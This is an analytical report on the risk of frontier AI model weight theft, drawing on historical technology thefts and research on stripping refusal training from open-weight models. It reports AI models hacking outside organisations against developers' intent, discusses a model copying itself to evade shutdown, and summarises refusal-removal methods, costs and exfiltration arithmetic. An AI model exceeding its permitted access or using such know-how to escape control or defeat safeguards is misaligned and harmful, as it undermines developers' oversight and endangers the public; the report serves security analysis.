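The International AI Safety Report 2026 found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have become public since, and the news in December 2026 was about weak defences. Weights have leaked after developers shared them with outsiders, and thieves have taken other secrets from AI companies, but these incidents differ from breaking in and copying a closed model's weights.

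There is plenty of evidence that people are trying to infiltrate AI companies. In a filing before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure current employees. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation into such threats, including a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room.

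The companies appear to take the danger seriously. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and installed turnstiles and tented areas in its offices. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the building that houses its main AI lab. These measures are aimed at insiders and visitors, but they cannot show whether anyone got past security before they were introduced.

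In September 2026, news emerged that three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). The break-in was a test carried out as part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). Getting into a company's systems is also only one stage of stealing its weights. But Hacktron has far fewer resources than a state, so the case counts against the assumption that only large organisations can get past a frontier developer's outer defences.

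Companies also lose control of information without being attacked. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in March 2026, a misconfigured publishing system revealed details of Anthropic's Mythos Preview before the company intended. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. These mistakes didn't involve weights, which are much larger and stored in fewer places, but they suggest that any estimate of p should account for carelessness.

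### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic reported that three of its models had hacked outside organisations (Young, 2026, *Anthropic finds three hacks by its AI models after OpenAI disclosure*).

Nobody has publicly confirmed that any weights left OpenAI or Anthropic in these incidents. A model can attack another company by sending commands over the internet while its weights stay on the developer's servers. In that case the developer can stop the attack by shutting the model down, but if the model had copied itself elsewhere, the copy could continue.

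Even so, the incidents weaken an assumption behind safety cases that rely on security. They show that models can act against outsiders in ways their developers did not intend, and that the developers may find out late. Anthropic found its three cases only after OpenAI's disclosure. A model that can break into an outside company also has some of the skills needed to get past its own developer's defences.

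Sending commands to a hacked computer takes very little data, while copying a model means sending terabytes. A limit on outgoing data could therefore stop a model from exporting itself but not from attacking someone else.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

The public learns of a theft only if the developer notices it and tells someone. According to RAND, most intrusions by sophisticated attackers go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer that discovers a theft may prefer to keep quiet, and California's law does not clearly require it to report a theft that has injured nobody.

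The record so far rules out little, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose five companies have each held weights worth stealing for three years, giving 15 company-years without a known theft. If every theft became public, this record would be compatible with a yearly theft rate of up to about 18% per company, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no thefts would be below 5%. If developers instead noticed 40% of thefts and disclosed half of those, only one theft in five would become public, and the record would be compatible with a rate of up to about 90%.

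The record is better evidence about some kinds of theft than others. If an employee posted a leading model's weights online, people would download them and the developer would soon find out. No such case is known, which is fairly good evidence that this kind of leak is rare. Criminals who sold copies would also risk attention, since any buyer could talk. A state that stole a model for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so the record is compatible with several such thefts or with none.

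Past years are also an imperfect guide to the next one. The models of 2023 were less useful for hacking or AI research than those of 2026, and a state that did not think the earlier ones worth a major operation may have changed its mind. A developer therefore should not cite the clean record as a reason for a very low p, at least for theft by states, though none of this is evidence that a theft has occurred.

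### Forecasts of theft

The best-known forecast is part of AI 2027, a scenario that a group of AI forecasters published in April 2025. In it, China steals the weights of the leading US company's best model early in 2027. That date has not arrived, so the prediction can't be checked yet.

The scenario's picture of security has held up reasonably well. It put its fictional company at SL2 in early 2026, working towards SL3 and still far from protection against states. The reviews reported in December 2026 put the real companies slightly ahead of that. Being right about defences only modestly supports the prediction of a theft, because it leaves open whether China will decide to act.

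Goals for better defences have become a little less ambitious. In May 2025 Thiergart said the task force aimed to make SL5 possible within three years, preferably sooner, and thought the underlying infrastructure needed to be ready in one to two. By March 2026 the target date was 2028 or 2029. If AI 2027's date for the theft is roughly right, SL5 will come too late to prevent it.

The 7% forecast on Metaculus covers only a confirmed theft of OpenAI's weights before 2027, so if the question resolves "no", we would still know little about whether anyone has stolen them.

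### Whether AI helps thieves more than defenders

RAND's scores describe what attackers could do in 2024, before AI agents could carry out much of an attack. Anthropic's September 2026 report on the misuse of Claude, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, concludes that AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between individuals and state operations. An activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each attacked multiple victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

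One case involved criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money. An attacker started with a single stolen developer token, which works like a password for software, and gained full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another attack, the criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. That is close to the size of a large model's weights, so states are no longer the only attackers able to move that much data.

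A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malicious software and, if so, to rebuild the software until the products no longer detected it. Attackers normally have to do more work each time defenders learn to recognise a tool, but this group could recover from detection with little human work.

These cases are limited evidence about weight theft, because Anthropic chose the most notable operations it had caught and the victims were probably easier targets than a frontier developer. But the attackers in the hacking cases used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable or Mythos, so those cases do not show the full extent to which AI can help attackers.

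Speed currently favours the attacker as well. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. Many organisations cannot repair their systems that quickly. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new AI tools sooner than defenders, who have to evaluate a tool, get approval and coordinate before using it on important systems. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter in August 2026 urging businesses and governments to prepare for such attacks.

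Frontier developers are better placed than most defenders because they can use their strongest models to search their own software for flaws before anyone outside has access to those models. They also control their own code, so they do not have to wait for a vendor to fix it. In the longer term, this could shift the advantage back to them, if they fix the flaws and their own AI agents do not open new routes to the weights.

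For now, AI probably helps thieves more than defenders, mainly by bringing criminals' abilities closer to those of state hackers. An SL3 rating assumes criminals of the kind RAND studied in 2024, so a developer could keep every control in place and still become less secure as criminals improve. Physical limits on outgoing data should hold up best, because a better hacking tool cannot make a cable carry more data than its hardware allows. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic enforces its limits through the network rather than in the dedicated hardware that SL4 requires, so an intruder who gained control of the network might be able to remove them.

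## What stolen technologies of the past show

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights, so evidence about what follows such a theft must come mostly from other technologies. Four facts about each past theft matter for a safety case: what the thieves took, how long it had been secret, how long they needed to put it to use, and who else got it afterwards.

### The atomic bomb and the B-29

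The United States set up the Manhattan Project in 1942 to build an atomic bomb, and Soviet spies reported on it as it progressed. According to an interview published by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Roosevelt and Churchill had partly merged their countries' programmes, and for a couple of years Moscow learned about the project chiefly through British sources. Agents at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, later supplied details of the design.

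The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. It needed uranium, reactors and plutonium factories as well as a design, and its scientists had to check what the spies had sent. The historian David Holloway, quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), says that Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, could not tell colleagues about the espionage. Instead, he suggested promising lines of research in meetings, and the physicists did the work themselves. Soviet leaders were slow to speed up the project partly because Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, doubted the intelligence.

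The Federation of American Scientists reports that, by some estimates, the spies saved Soviet scientists about two years. American forecasts from the time provide a rough check on that figure. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that the physicist Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that a Soviet bomb might take six years, and that Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted in 1946 that it would take five. According to the historian Houghton, the official consensus among American intelligence, scientists and political leaders was that 1953 was the earliest probable date.

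Espionage was only part of the reason the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 rather than in 1953, as the Americans had expected. The Americans had also underestimated Soviet science and industry. If espionage saved the Soviets about two years, it shortened the American monopoly on the bomb from roughly six years to four. The Soviet Union later gave China technical help with nuclear weapons, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

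The Soviets copied the American B-29 bomber faster. The B-29 first flew in 1942, and in 1944 several made emergency landings on Soviet territory after raids on Japan. The United States had refused to supply the bomber to its ally, so the Soviets kept three of the planes. According to CBS News, they left one untouched as a model, flew another and took the third apart.

Stalin ordered a copy of the B-29 in June 1945. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* describes instructions to dismantle one in the reverse of Boeing's assembly order and send each part to a suitable factory. The copy, the Tu-4, flew in May 1947 and entered service in 1949. Although the designers had a complete aircraft to measure and the support of all of Soviet industry, they fitted a Soviet engine instead of copying the American one. Factories built 847 Tu-4s, and China's air force flew some until 1988. But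 by 1949 jet fighters were already making propeller-driven bombers obsolete, so the Tu-4 had lost part of its value before it was ready.

### Centrifuge designs and their resale

In 1972 the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan began working on technology for URENCO, a British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment company. Its gas centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope used in reactors and bombs. The three countries had agreed to develop the technology together only two years earlier.

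The plant at Almelo in the Netherlands was officially secure, but The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* reports that its centrifuge building contained a snack shop and that workers without full clearance routinely walked through. Colleagues were not suspicious when they saw A. Q. Khan there with a notebook. He returned to Pakistan with stolen designs in December 1975 and founded a laboratory the next year. Pakistan was enriching uranium by the early 1980s.

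Khan then began selling to other countries through the network he had built to buy parts for Pakistan, as RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* explains. Iran was the first customer, in 1987. Iran paid $3 million for the designs and a starter kit of components, according to Treverton and Arms in *The father of Iran's nuclear programme*. North Korea and Libya followed. The CIA knew of the Iranian sale by 1989, but its analysts thought it was a one-off or had led nowhere. The public still doesn't know everything Khan sold, or to whom, as Laufer (2005) points out in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*.

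This history is a problem for a safety case that assumes a state would keep a stolen model to itself. Pakistan wanted the centrifuges for its own weapons, but someone inside its programme passed the designs to three more countries. Anthropic's argument about leaked weights also depends on finding a leak and shutting it down. The CIA found this leak within about two years, but the sales went on for more than a decade.

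Two differences make the Khan case less alarming as a precedent for AI. The first resale came twelve years after the theft. A stolen model would be badly out of date by then, while a centrifuge design stays useful for decades. Khan's customers also still had to make the machines work. Libya had been buying from him since 1997, and in 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts there. Libya gave up its programme that December without a working enrichment plant. A stolen model would be easier to supply, though, because the seller would only need to copy a file, whereas Khan needed a factory in Malaysia to serve these customers.

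### A hacking tool that escaped

EternalBlue was an exploit, software that uses a flaw in another program to break into a computer. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used it against Windows for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw, according to security expert Schneier's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*. The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017) reports that the agency had considered disclosing the flaw because officials knew how dangerous the exploit would be in other hands.

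A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. According to Wikipedia, the group tried to auction the tool, found no buyer and published it on 14 April.

Criminals and states began using the leaked NSA tools within weeks. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reports that one of the tools had infected more than 400,000 computers before WannaCry, the first famous attack. WannaCry began on 12 May, four weeks after the tools were published. It locked people's files, demanded payment and reached at least 150 countries, according to Fortune (2017). NotPetya, which used the same flaw, followed on 27 June. Western governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

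Defenders had an unusually good chance to prepare. A free patch was available a month before the leak and two months before WannaCry, but many organisations had not installed it. Safety cases that rely on society adapting in time should allow for such delays. Adapting to a stolen model would probably take longer, because no single patch could protect against everything the model can do.

The case also shows that a state can lose what it holds. If a state steals a model, others can then steal it from the state as well as from the developer, even if the state intends to keep it secret. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer and the state each have an independent 5% chance per year of losing the weights. Over five years, the chance that at least one loses them is about 40%, compared with 23% for the developer alone. Estimates of the expected harm from theft by a state should therefore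 include the chance that someone else steals the weights from that state.

### Small secrets from well-defended firms

RSA, an American security company, made SecurID tokens, small devices that show a new login code every minute. Each token calculates its codes from a secret number called a seed. WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told* reports that RSA kept the seeds on one well-protected server, which staff called the "seed warehouse".

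In March 2011 RSA disclosed that hackers had stolen information about SecurID, which some 40 million people used. About two months later, hackers attacked the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Lockheed confirmed that the RSA theft had played a direct role, though RSA still refused to say exactly what the thieves had (The Register, 2011). The published cost to RSA was about $66 million, part of it for replacing tokens, according to course slides from Boston University.

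Microsoft lost something even smaller, a cryptographic key for signing the digital passes that let people into their email. It created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in 2021, but the key still worked in 2023. Duo's *CSRB*, a summary of a US government review, says hackers broke into a Microsoft engineer's device, perhaps as early as 2021. They were reading victims' email by May 2023.

According to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, Microsoft at first assumed the hackers had used ordinary phishing. After discovering the forged passes, it found 21 more affected organisations and 503 accounts. Nine months later it was still revising its account of the theft. If the key was stolen in 2021, Microsoft failed to notice for about two years.

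Both thefts support the view that a determined attacker can reach a good company's most valuable secrets. They are weaker evidence about model weights because the stolen files were much smaller, and limits on outgoing data do little to protect small files. RSA replaced tokens and Microsoft could cancel its key, which made the stolen copies useless, but an AI developer cannot disable stolen weights.

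Neither RSA's seeds nor Microsoft's key is known to have spread beyond the original thieves. The spies had good reason to keep them private, since the victims would have replaced them on discovering the theft, and the stolen copies would have stopped working. A state with stolen weights would have less to fear from discovery, because its copy would still work.

### The leaks of LLaMA and Mistral's model

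In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that about a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. gHacks' *Brace for impact* quotes a user who had the smallest version running by 4 March, the day after the link appeared. That version needed about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which one high-end gaming card could supply.

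That June, two US senators wrote to Meta to complain that its vetting of researchers seemed to have been minimal and that anyone in the world could now use the model without monitoring (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). The following month, Meta released the model's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. An anonymous model called Miqu appeared on 4chan, and users guessed that it was Mistral's. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Mistral had built the model on Llama 2, which was released in July 2023, so the model had been private for less than seven months.

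The leaked copy was quantised, meaning it stored the model's numbers less precisely to save space. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, it still equalled or beat Mistral's best openly available model in most early tests, and on one benchmark, only GPT-4 did better.

Limits on outgoing data slow a thief less if the thief can shrink the model first. If a two-terabyte model stores each number in 16 bits, a 4-bit version takes up about half a terabyte, and copying it at 100 megabits per second takes 11 hours instead of 44. The thief would need enough access to make the smaller version inside the developer's network, but the model might lose little of its ability. Mistral had also watermarked the copy. A watermark can help a company find out who leaked a model, but it cannot stop anyone from running the model.

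Both leaks began with people outside the company who had legitimate copies, so they show the risk of sharing weights, not of break-ins. Sharing access to a running model creates the same problem. After outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a vendor in April 2026, a security executive told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at the 40 companies in the programme probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen".

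These leaks are better evidence about what happens after weights get out. Strangers were running the models within days, and neither company could get the weights back. But neither model was dangerous enough to show how much harm such a leak could do.

### Know-how that does not travel

Many thieves have struggled to use what they stole. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that modern weapons have become so complex that stolen designs no longer give a rival much of a shortcut. Before the First World War, they note, Germany took three to five years to match Britain's revolutionary battleship, the Dreadnought. China spent about twenty years developing the J-20 to rival the American F-22 stealth fighter, and they judge the J-20 to be still inferior.

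China had plenty of stolen material to work from. Its hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took some 50 terabytes of data, including designs for American stealth fighters. It also obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. Yet the J-20 took about as long to develop as the F-22. Estimates put its cost at $100 million to $120 million per aircraft, against about $143 million for the F-22, so China saved something but still had to do most of the work. (The theft itself is bad news for AI developers. More than a decade ago, a state could already copy many times the size of a large model's weights.)

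The Gillis give two reasons why imitation is so hard. First, a country needs suitable laboratories, factories and trained workers before it can use a foreign design. A spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

Second, much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it by experience and cannot fully write it down. The Gillis quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. When the United States needed more of a nuclear warhead material codenamed Fogbank, it had few records of how to make it, and most of the experts had left. Recreating it took ten years and more than $90 million. The knowledge is also spread across large organisations. More than 6,000 engineers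 worked on the F-35 fighter, so a defector could bring only a small part of the knowledge needed to copy it.

Jet engines were the J-20's weakest point. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, and one of the engines meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test. Chinese engines in an earlier copy of a Russian fighter reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flight hours, compared with every 400 for the original.

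China has made progress since the Gillis wrote. A J-20 with Chinese engines appeared in public in 2021, according to *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A* (Li, 2026). The upgraded J-20A flew in rehearsals for the Zhuhai airshow on 4 December 2026, and *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) describes a rapidly growing fleet. But the move to the more advanced WS-15 engine is still the key question, according to *FOTO Analitičari su ovo dugo čekali* (Jutarnji list, 2026). The Gillis were right that copying is slow, but it is possible.

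The machines that make the most advanced computer chips have also been hard to copy. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and US pressure has kept them out of China. TrendForce (2025), summarising a Reuters investigation, reports that a Chinese team completed a prototype in early 2025, using parts from older ASML machines. The prototype could generate the light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but 2030 seemed more realistic. In 2026 Reuters still described the machine as years from production.

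Former ASML engineers working under false names built China's prototype EUV lithography system. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* quotes a source who said the prototype would have been impossible without them. A rival can therefore acquire tacit knowledge by hiring the people who have it, though this takes longer than copying a file.

Other scholars dispute how far the Gillis' argument extends. Some scholars the Gillis criticise claim that software is easier to imitate than heavy weapons because it needs no large industrial base. Michael Horowitz, a critic of the Gillis' argument who continued the debate in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), had earlier warned that military technology could become more "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products. The distinction between making a machine and running a program matters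 most for AI.

### Blueprint or exploit

The cases fall into two groups, according to what the thief had to do with the stolen item.

| What thieves or leakers took | How long it had been secret | Time until someone used it | Who else got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb design | Stolen during development | About four years | China, with Soviet help |
| B-29 bomber | Two years after its first flight | Two years from Stalin's order to first flight | China |
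| Centrifuge designs | A few years | Roughly five years | Iran, North Korea, Libya |
| EternalBlue | More than five years | Less than a month after publication | Anyone |
| RSA seeds | Not known | About two months after disclosure | Nobody known |
| Microsoft signing key | At least five years | Possibly two years | Nobody known |
| LLaMA weights | About a week after first sharing | One day | Anyone |
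| Mistral's model | Less than seven months | A few days | Anyone |

In the first three cases the thief had to manufacture something, which took years. The others involved digital items that worked as soon as somebody had a copy. (The Microsoft hackers may have waited two years, but nothing suggests that they spent the time learning to use the key.)

Weights belong with the digital items. They are the finished product of training, not instructions for repeating it. The closest equivalent in the Gillis' example would be a thief who obtained a complete F-22 and could duplicate it at almost no cost, without knowing how Lockheed shaped the wings. A stolen model is also easy to check. Kurchatov's physicists had to repeat experiments to find out whether the spies' reports were true, while someone with a copy of a model can run it to see whether it works.

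A frontier model is harder to run than EternalBlue or the version of LLaMA that fitted on a gaming card. The thief needs many specialised processors and engineers who can spread the model across them. The developer's own software for this may not come with the weights. These requirements might delay a small criminal group for weeks or stop it. They would be a much smaller obstacle for a state or a company that already runs large open-weight models, because the skills are much the same.

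A thief who lacks the developer's tacit knowledge will find it much harder to build the next model than to use the stolen one. Weights do not include the training data, the developer's methods or the experiments that failed. To keep up, the thief would have to reproduce this knowledge, hire people who have it or steal again. The Gillis' argument therefore has some force if the concern is that a rival state will use a stolen model to overtake its developer, though a model that can do AI research might supply part of the missing know-how.

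Tacit knowledge is much less of an obstacle where the harm comes from simply using the stolen model. A criminal who wants it to find software flaws needs no help from the developer's training team. For biological weapons, tacit knowledge is still an obstacle, but at a later stage, because somebody has to carry out the laboratory work. A safety case can rely on that obstacle only if the model cannot teach people to overcome it, which is why OpenAI tested gpt-oss on practical laboratory know-how.

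A stolen model is worse than a stolen exploit in one respect. Microsoft's patch protected every computer that installed it from EternalBlue. Software developers can also patch the flaws a stolen model has found, but the thief can use the model to look for more.

### Secrets and thefts missing from the list

These cases are a biased sample because they include only discovered thefts. Secrets that nobody stole are missing, which makes theft look more common than it is. Suppose thieves stole 30 closely guarded technologies and half of the thefts were later discovered. The list would contain 15 cases whether there were 100 such technologies or 1,000, so we can't estimate the chance that any particular one will be stolen from the list's length.

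The historical record also leaves out thefts that nobody detected, which makes theft look rarer than it was. Oscar Seborer, an engineer at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union information about the atomic bomb's design between 1944 and 1946. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that his role stayed hidden for 70 years, even though historians had studied the project's spies more closely than almost any others.

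The two omissions push the apparent frequency of theft in opposite directions, but there is no reason to think they cancel out. To find the real rate, a historian would have to start with a list of secrets, such as everything a government classified at its highest level in a particular year, and find out what happened to each. Even that list would be wrong for a while, just as a list checked in 2015 would have counted EternalBlue as a secret successfully kept.

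Some kinds of theft are also more likely to be discovered than others. The West learned of the Soviet bomb because it exploded and of the Tu-4 because it flew at an air show, and WannaCry displayed a ransom demand on its victims' screens. If a spy agency quietly reads stolen plans, the theft may never become known. The known cases therefore probably exaggerate how often thieves publish or resell what they take.

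This bias has less effect on the difference in speed. Digital tools by nature work soon after someone copies them, however the theft came to light, and the LLaMA leak showed that weights do too. Developers can therefore use these cases to judge how quickly a thief could start using a stolen model, but they need other evidence to estimate the chance of theft.

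## Whether refusal training survives when an attacker has the weights

After the LLaMA leak, outsiders had the model running within days. A thief who wants a stolen model's help with something harmful must also overcome its training to refuse such requests. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly removed these refusals from models with downloadable weights, usually at little cost.

### Why refusals come off easily

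A language model learns most of what it knows in a long first stage of training on enormous amounts of text. Refusal training comes later and is much shorter. It influences when the model uses an ability but does little to erase it. According to *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), this is why a small amount of further training, or a single edit to the weights, can switch refusals off.

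Studies of models' internals support this explanation. Young (2026) reviews several in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* One found that a model trained to avoid toxic language kept the ability to produce it and only learned to bypass that ability. Another estimated that only about 3% of a model's weights are critical to safety, and that these are separate from the weights that make it useful. An attacker can therefore target a small part of the model and leave almost all the rest unchanged.

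Detecting a harmful request and refusing it also seem to be separate processes. *Minionese* (2026) describes experiments in which a model's internal activity still marked a request as harmful after a jailbreak had stopped the refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same split after further training for innocent purposes. An attacker only has to break the link between detection and refusal to get an answer.

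### What removal cost in 2023 and 2024

Meta invested heavily in safety training for Llama 2-Chat, which it released in 2023. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes undoing that training with one graphics processor and less than $200. The largest original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), while the fine-tuned version refused five. The fine-tuned version also scored about one percentage point higher than the original on each of two tests of general ability. It answered most requests involving copyright, a category missing from its fine-tuning examples, so an attacker does not need examples of every kind of request.

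The price soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the refusals of Meta's next large model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and those of a smaller version for less than 50 cents. The changes fit into a file of under 100 megabytes, so once one person has made and shared it, anyone with a copy of the model can add it without repeating the work.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) helped explain why refusal training was so easy to remove. They compared the internal activity of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless requests. In each model, they found a single direction in that activity that largely controlled refusal. When they suppressed it, the model stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless ones, including, in one case, a request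 to list the health benefits of yoga. A small permanent change to the weights had the same effect as suppressing the direction, with little damage to other abilities.

On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edit succeeded 78% of the time with the largest Qwen model but only 4% with the largest Llama 2 model. The Llama figure rose to 63% when Arditi and colleagues left out the system prompt, the instructions that a developer puts in front of every conversation. A thief can also leave it out, because it is text and not part of the weights.

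*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates the earlier single-direction account by finding distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons and refusing because a request is unclear. Suppressing one direction can leave other parts of the refusal behaviour intact. This might make refusal harder to remove, but attackers can switch to methods that do not depend on finding a direction.

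### The safety-gap study

Counting refusals shows whether a model will answer, but not whether its answers are any good. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tried to measure both. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They compared the original models with versions that they had either trained further, in one case on just 51 harmful requests and answers, or edited in the way Arditi and colleagues described. (They could not apply the edit to the 405-billion-parameter model.)

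To test knowledge, they used multiple-choice questions on topics related to weapons of mass destruction. The questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. To test compliance, they wrote 1,111 openly dangerous questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They then combined the two scores:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The "safety gap" is the difference in this figure before and after removal.

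The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while the altered versions complied with up to 95%. Removing the refusals hardly affected accuracy on biology questions, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest.

Together these results explain why the gap widened as models grew. Suppose removing refusals raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both a small model with 55% accuracy and a large model with 85% accuracy. Effective dangerous capability, which is compliance multiplied by accuracy, rises from 0.03 to 0.52 in the small model and from 0.04 to 0.81 in the large one. The two models look almost equally safe until somebody removes the refusals, so a developer who tests only the finished product would miss most of the difference.

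Removing refusals through further training lowered accuracy on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Removing them by editing the weights made little difference to the quality of answers.

The combined score is only a rough measure. Each question has four choices, so a model that knew nothing and complied with every request would still score 0.25 by guessing. Harmless multiple-choice questions are also a weak test of whether a model can guide someone through a long project, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the danger. They studied only two families of models, neither of which had training meant to resist tampering. The finding that knowledge survives is more reliable than any particular score because it does not depend on how they combined the two tests.

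### Newer and larger open models

Developers might have made refusals more durable since then. Young tested this in November 2026 by comparing older and newer releases from the same model families, using 972 harmful requests and several methods for removing refusals. An automatic judge decided whether each answer was a refusal. The table gives the best result for each of the larger models, which have 22 to 32 billion parameters.

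| Model | Requests refused originally | Requests refused after the most effective removal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (older) | 77% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (newer) | 90% | 14% |
| Gemma-2-27B (older) | 88% | 27% |
| Gemma-4-31B (newer) | 89% | 1% |
| OLMo-2-32B (older) | 83% | 4% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B (newer) | 84% | 11% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 (older) | 56% | 4% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 (newer) | 74% | 4% |

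The newer Qwen and Olmo models kept more of their refusals than their predecessors did, while the newer Gemma model kept far fewer. But Young gave each method a fixed amount of searching, and other people have removed more refusals without that limit. Publicly downloadable versions of the newer Qwen and Olmo models refused only 1.4% and 0.7% of the same requests, and each stayed within one percentage point of the original model's average ability. Someone has now reduced refusals to about 4% or less in each of the four newer models.

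Young ran most combinations of model and method only once, and repeated runs on smaller models gave noticeably different results. So the exact ranking of the models is uncertain, but this matters little to a thief, who can try several methods and keep the best result.

Frontier models are much larger. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism reports in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, that researchers have removed refusals from Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026), the study he cites, concludes that an attacker can change a model's behaviour in one field, such as cybersecurity, without weakening its other refusals. Hadley cautions that the outcome of removing refusals is less certain at this scale and that models often lose some ability. When he wrote, nobody outside the company that developed Kimi K3 knew how well the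 model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would withstand the same treatment.

Hadley's organisation also tested how 27 models responded to requests for help with terrorism. Two were versions whose safety training had already been removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all the models, 57% of responses were full refusals.

OpenAI tried to strip the refusals from its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, and published the result. Further training brought refusals close to zero. A year later, Hadley was not aware of any major open-weight developer that had run and published such a test. It is still reasonable to ask other open-weight developers to do so, and a developer of a closed model could run the same test to find out what a thief would get.

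Attackers also do not seem to need much expertise. In *White-Box Attacks on the Best Open-Weight Model*, someone with about a month's experience in AI safety describes getting Kimi K2.5 to give very detailed answers to harmful test questions.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, share the same weights, so a thief who took either would have both. In Anthropic's apps, when one of Fable 5's extra classifiers detects a dangerous request, for example in cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This switch protects the public without changing Fable 5's own abilities.

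Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models lets readers estimate how much cybersecurity capability the classifiers block. The classifiers trigger so consistently on hacking tests that Anthropic expects Fable 5 to perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

| Test | Mythos 5 without safeguards | Opus 4.8, roughly what Fable 5 users get |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a working exploit for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine | 88% of attempts | 9% |
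| Steps completed towards exploiting known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
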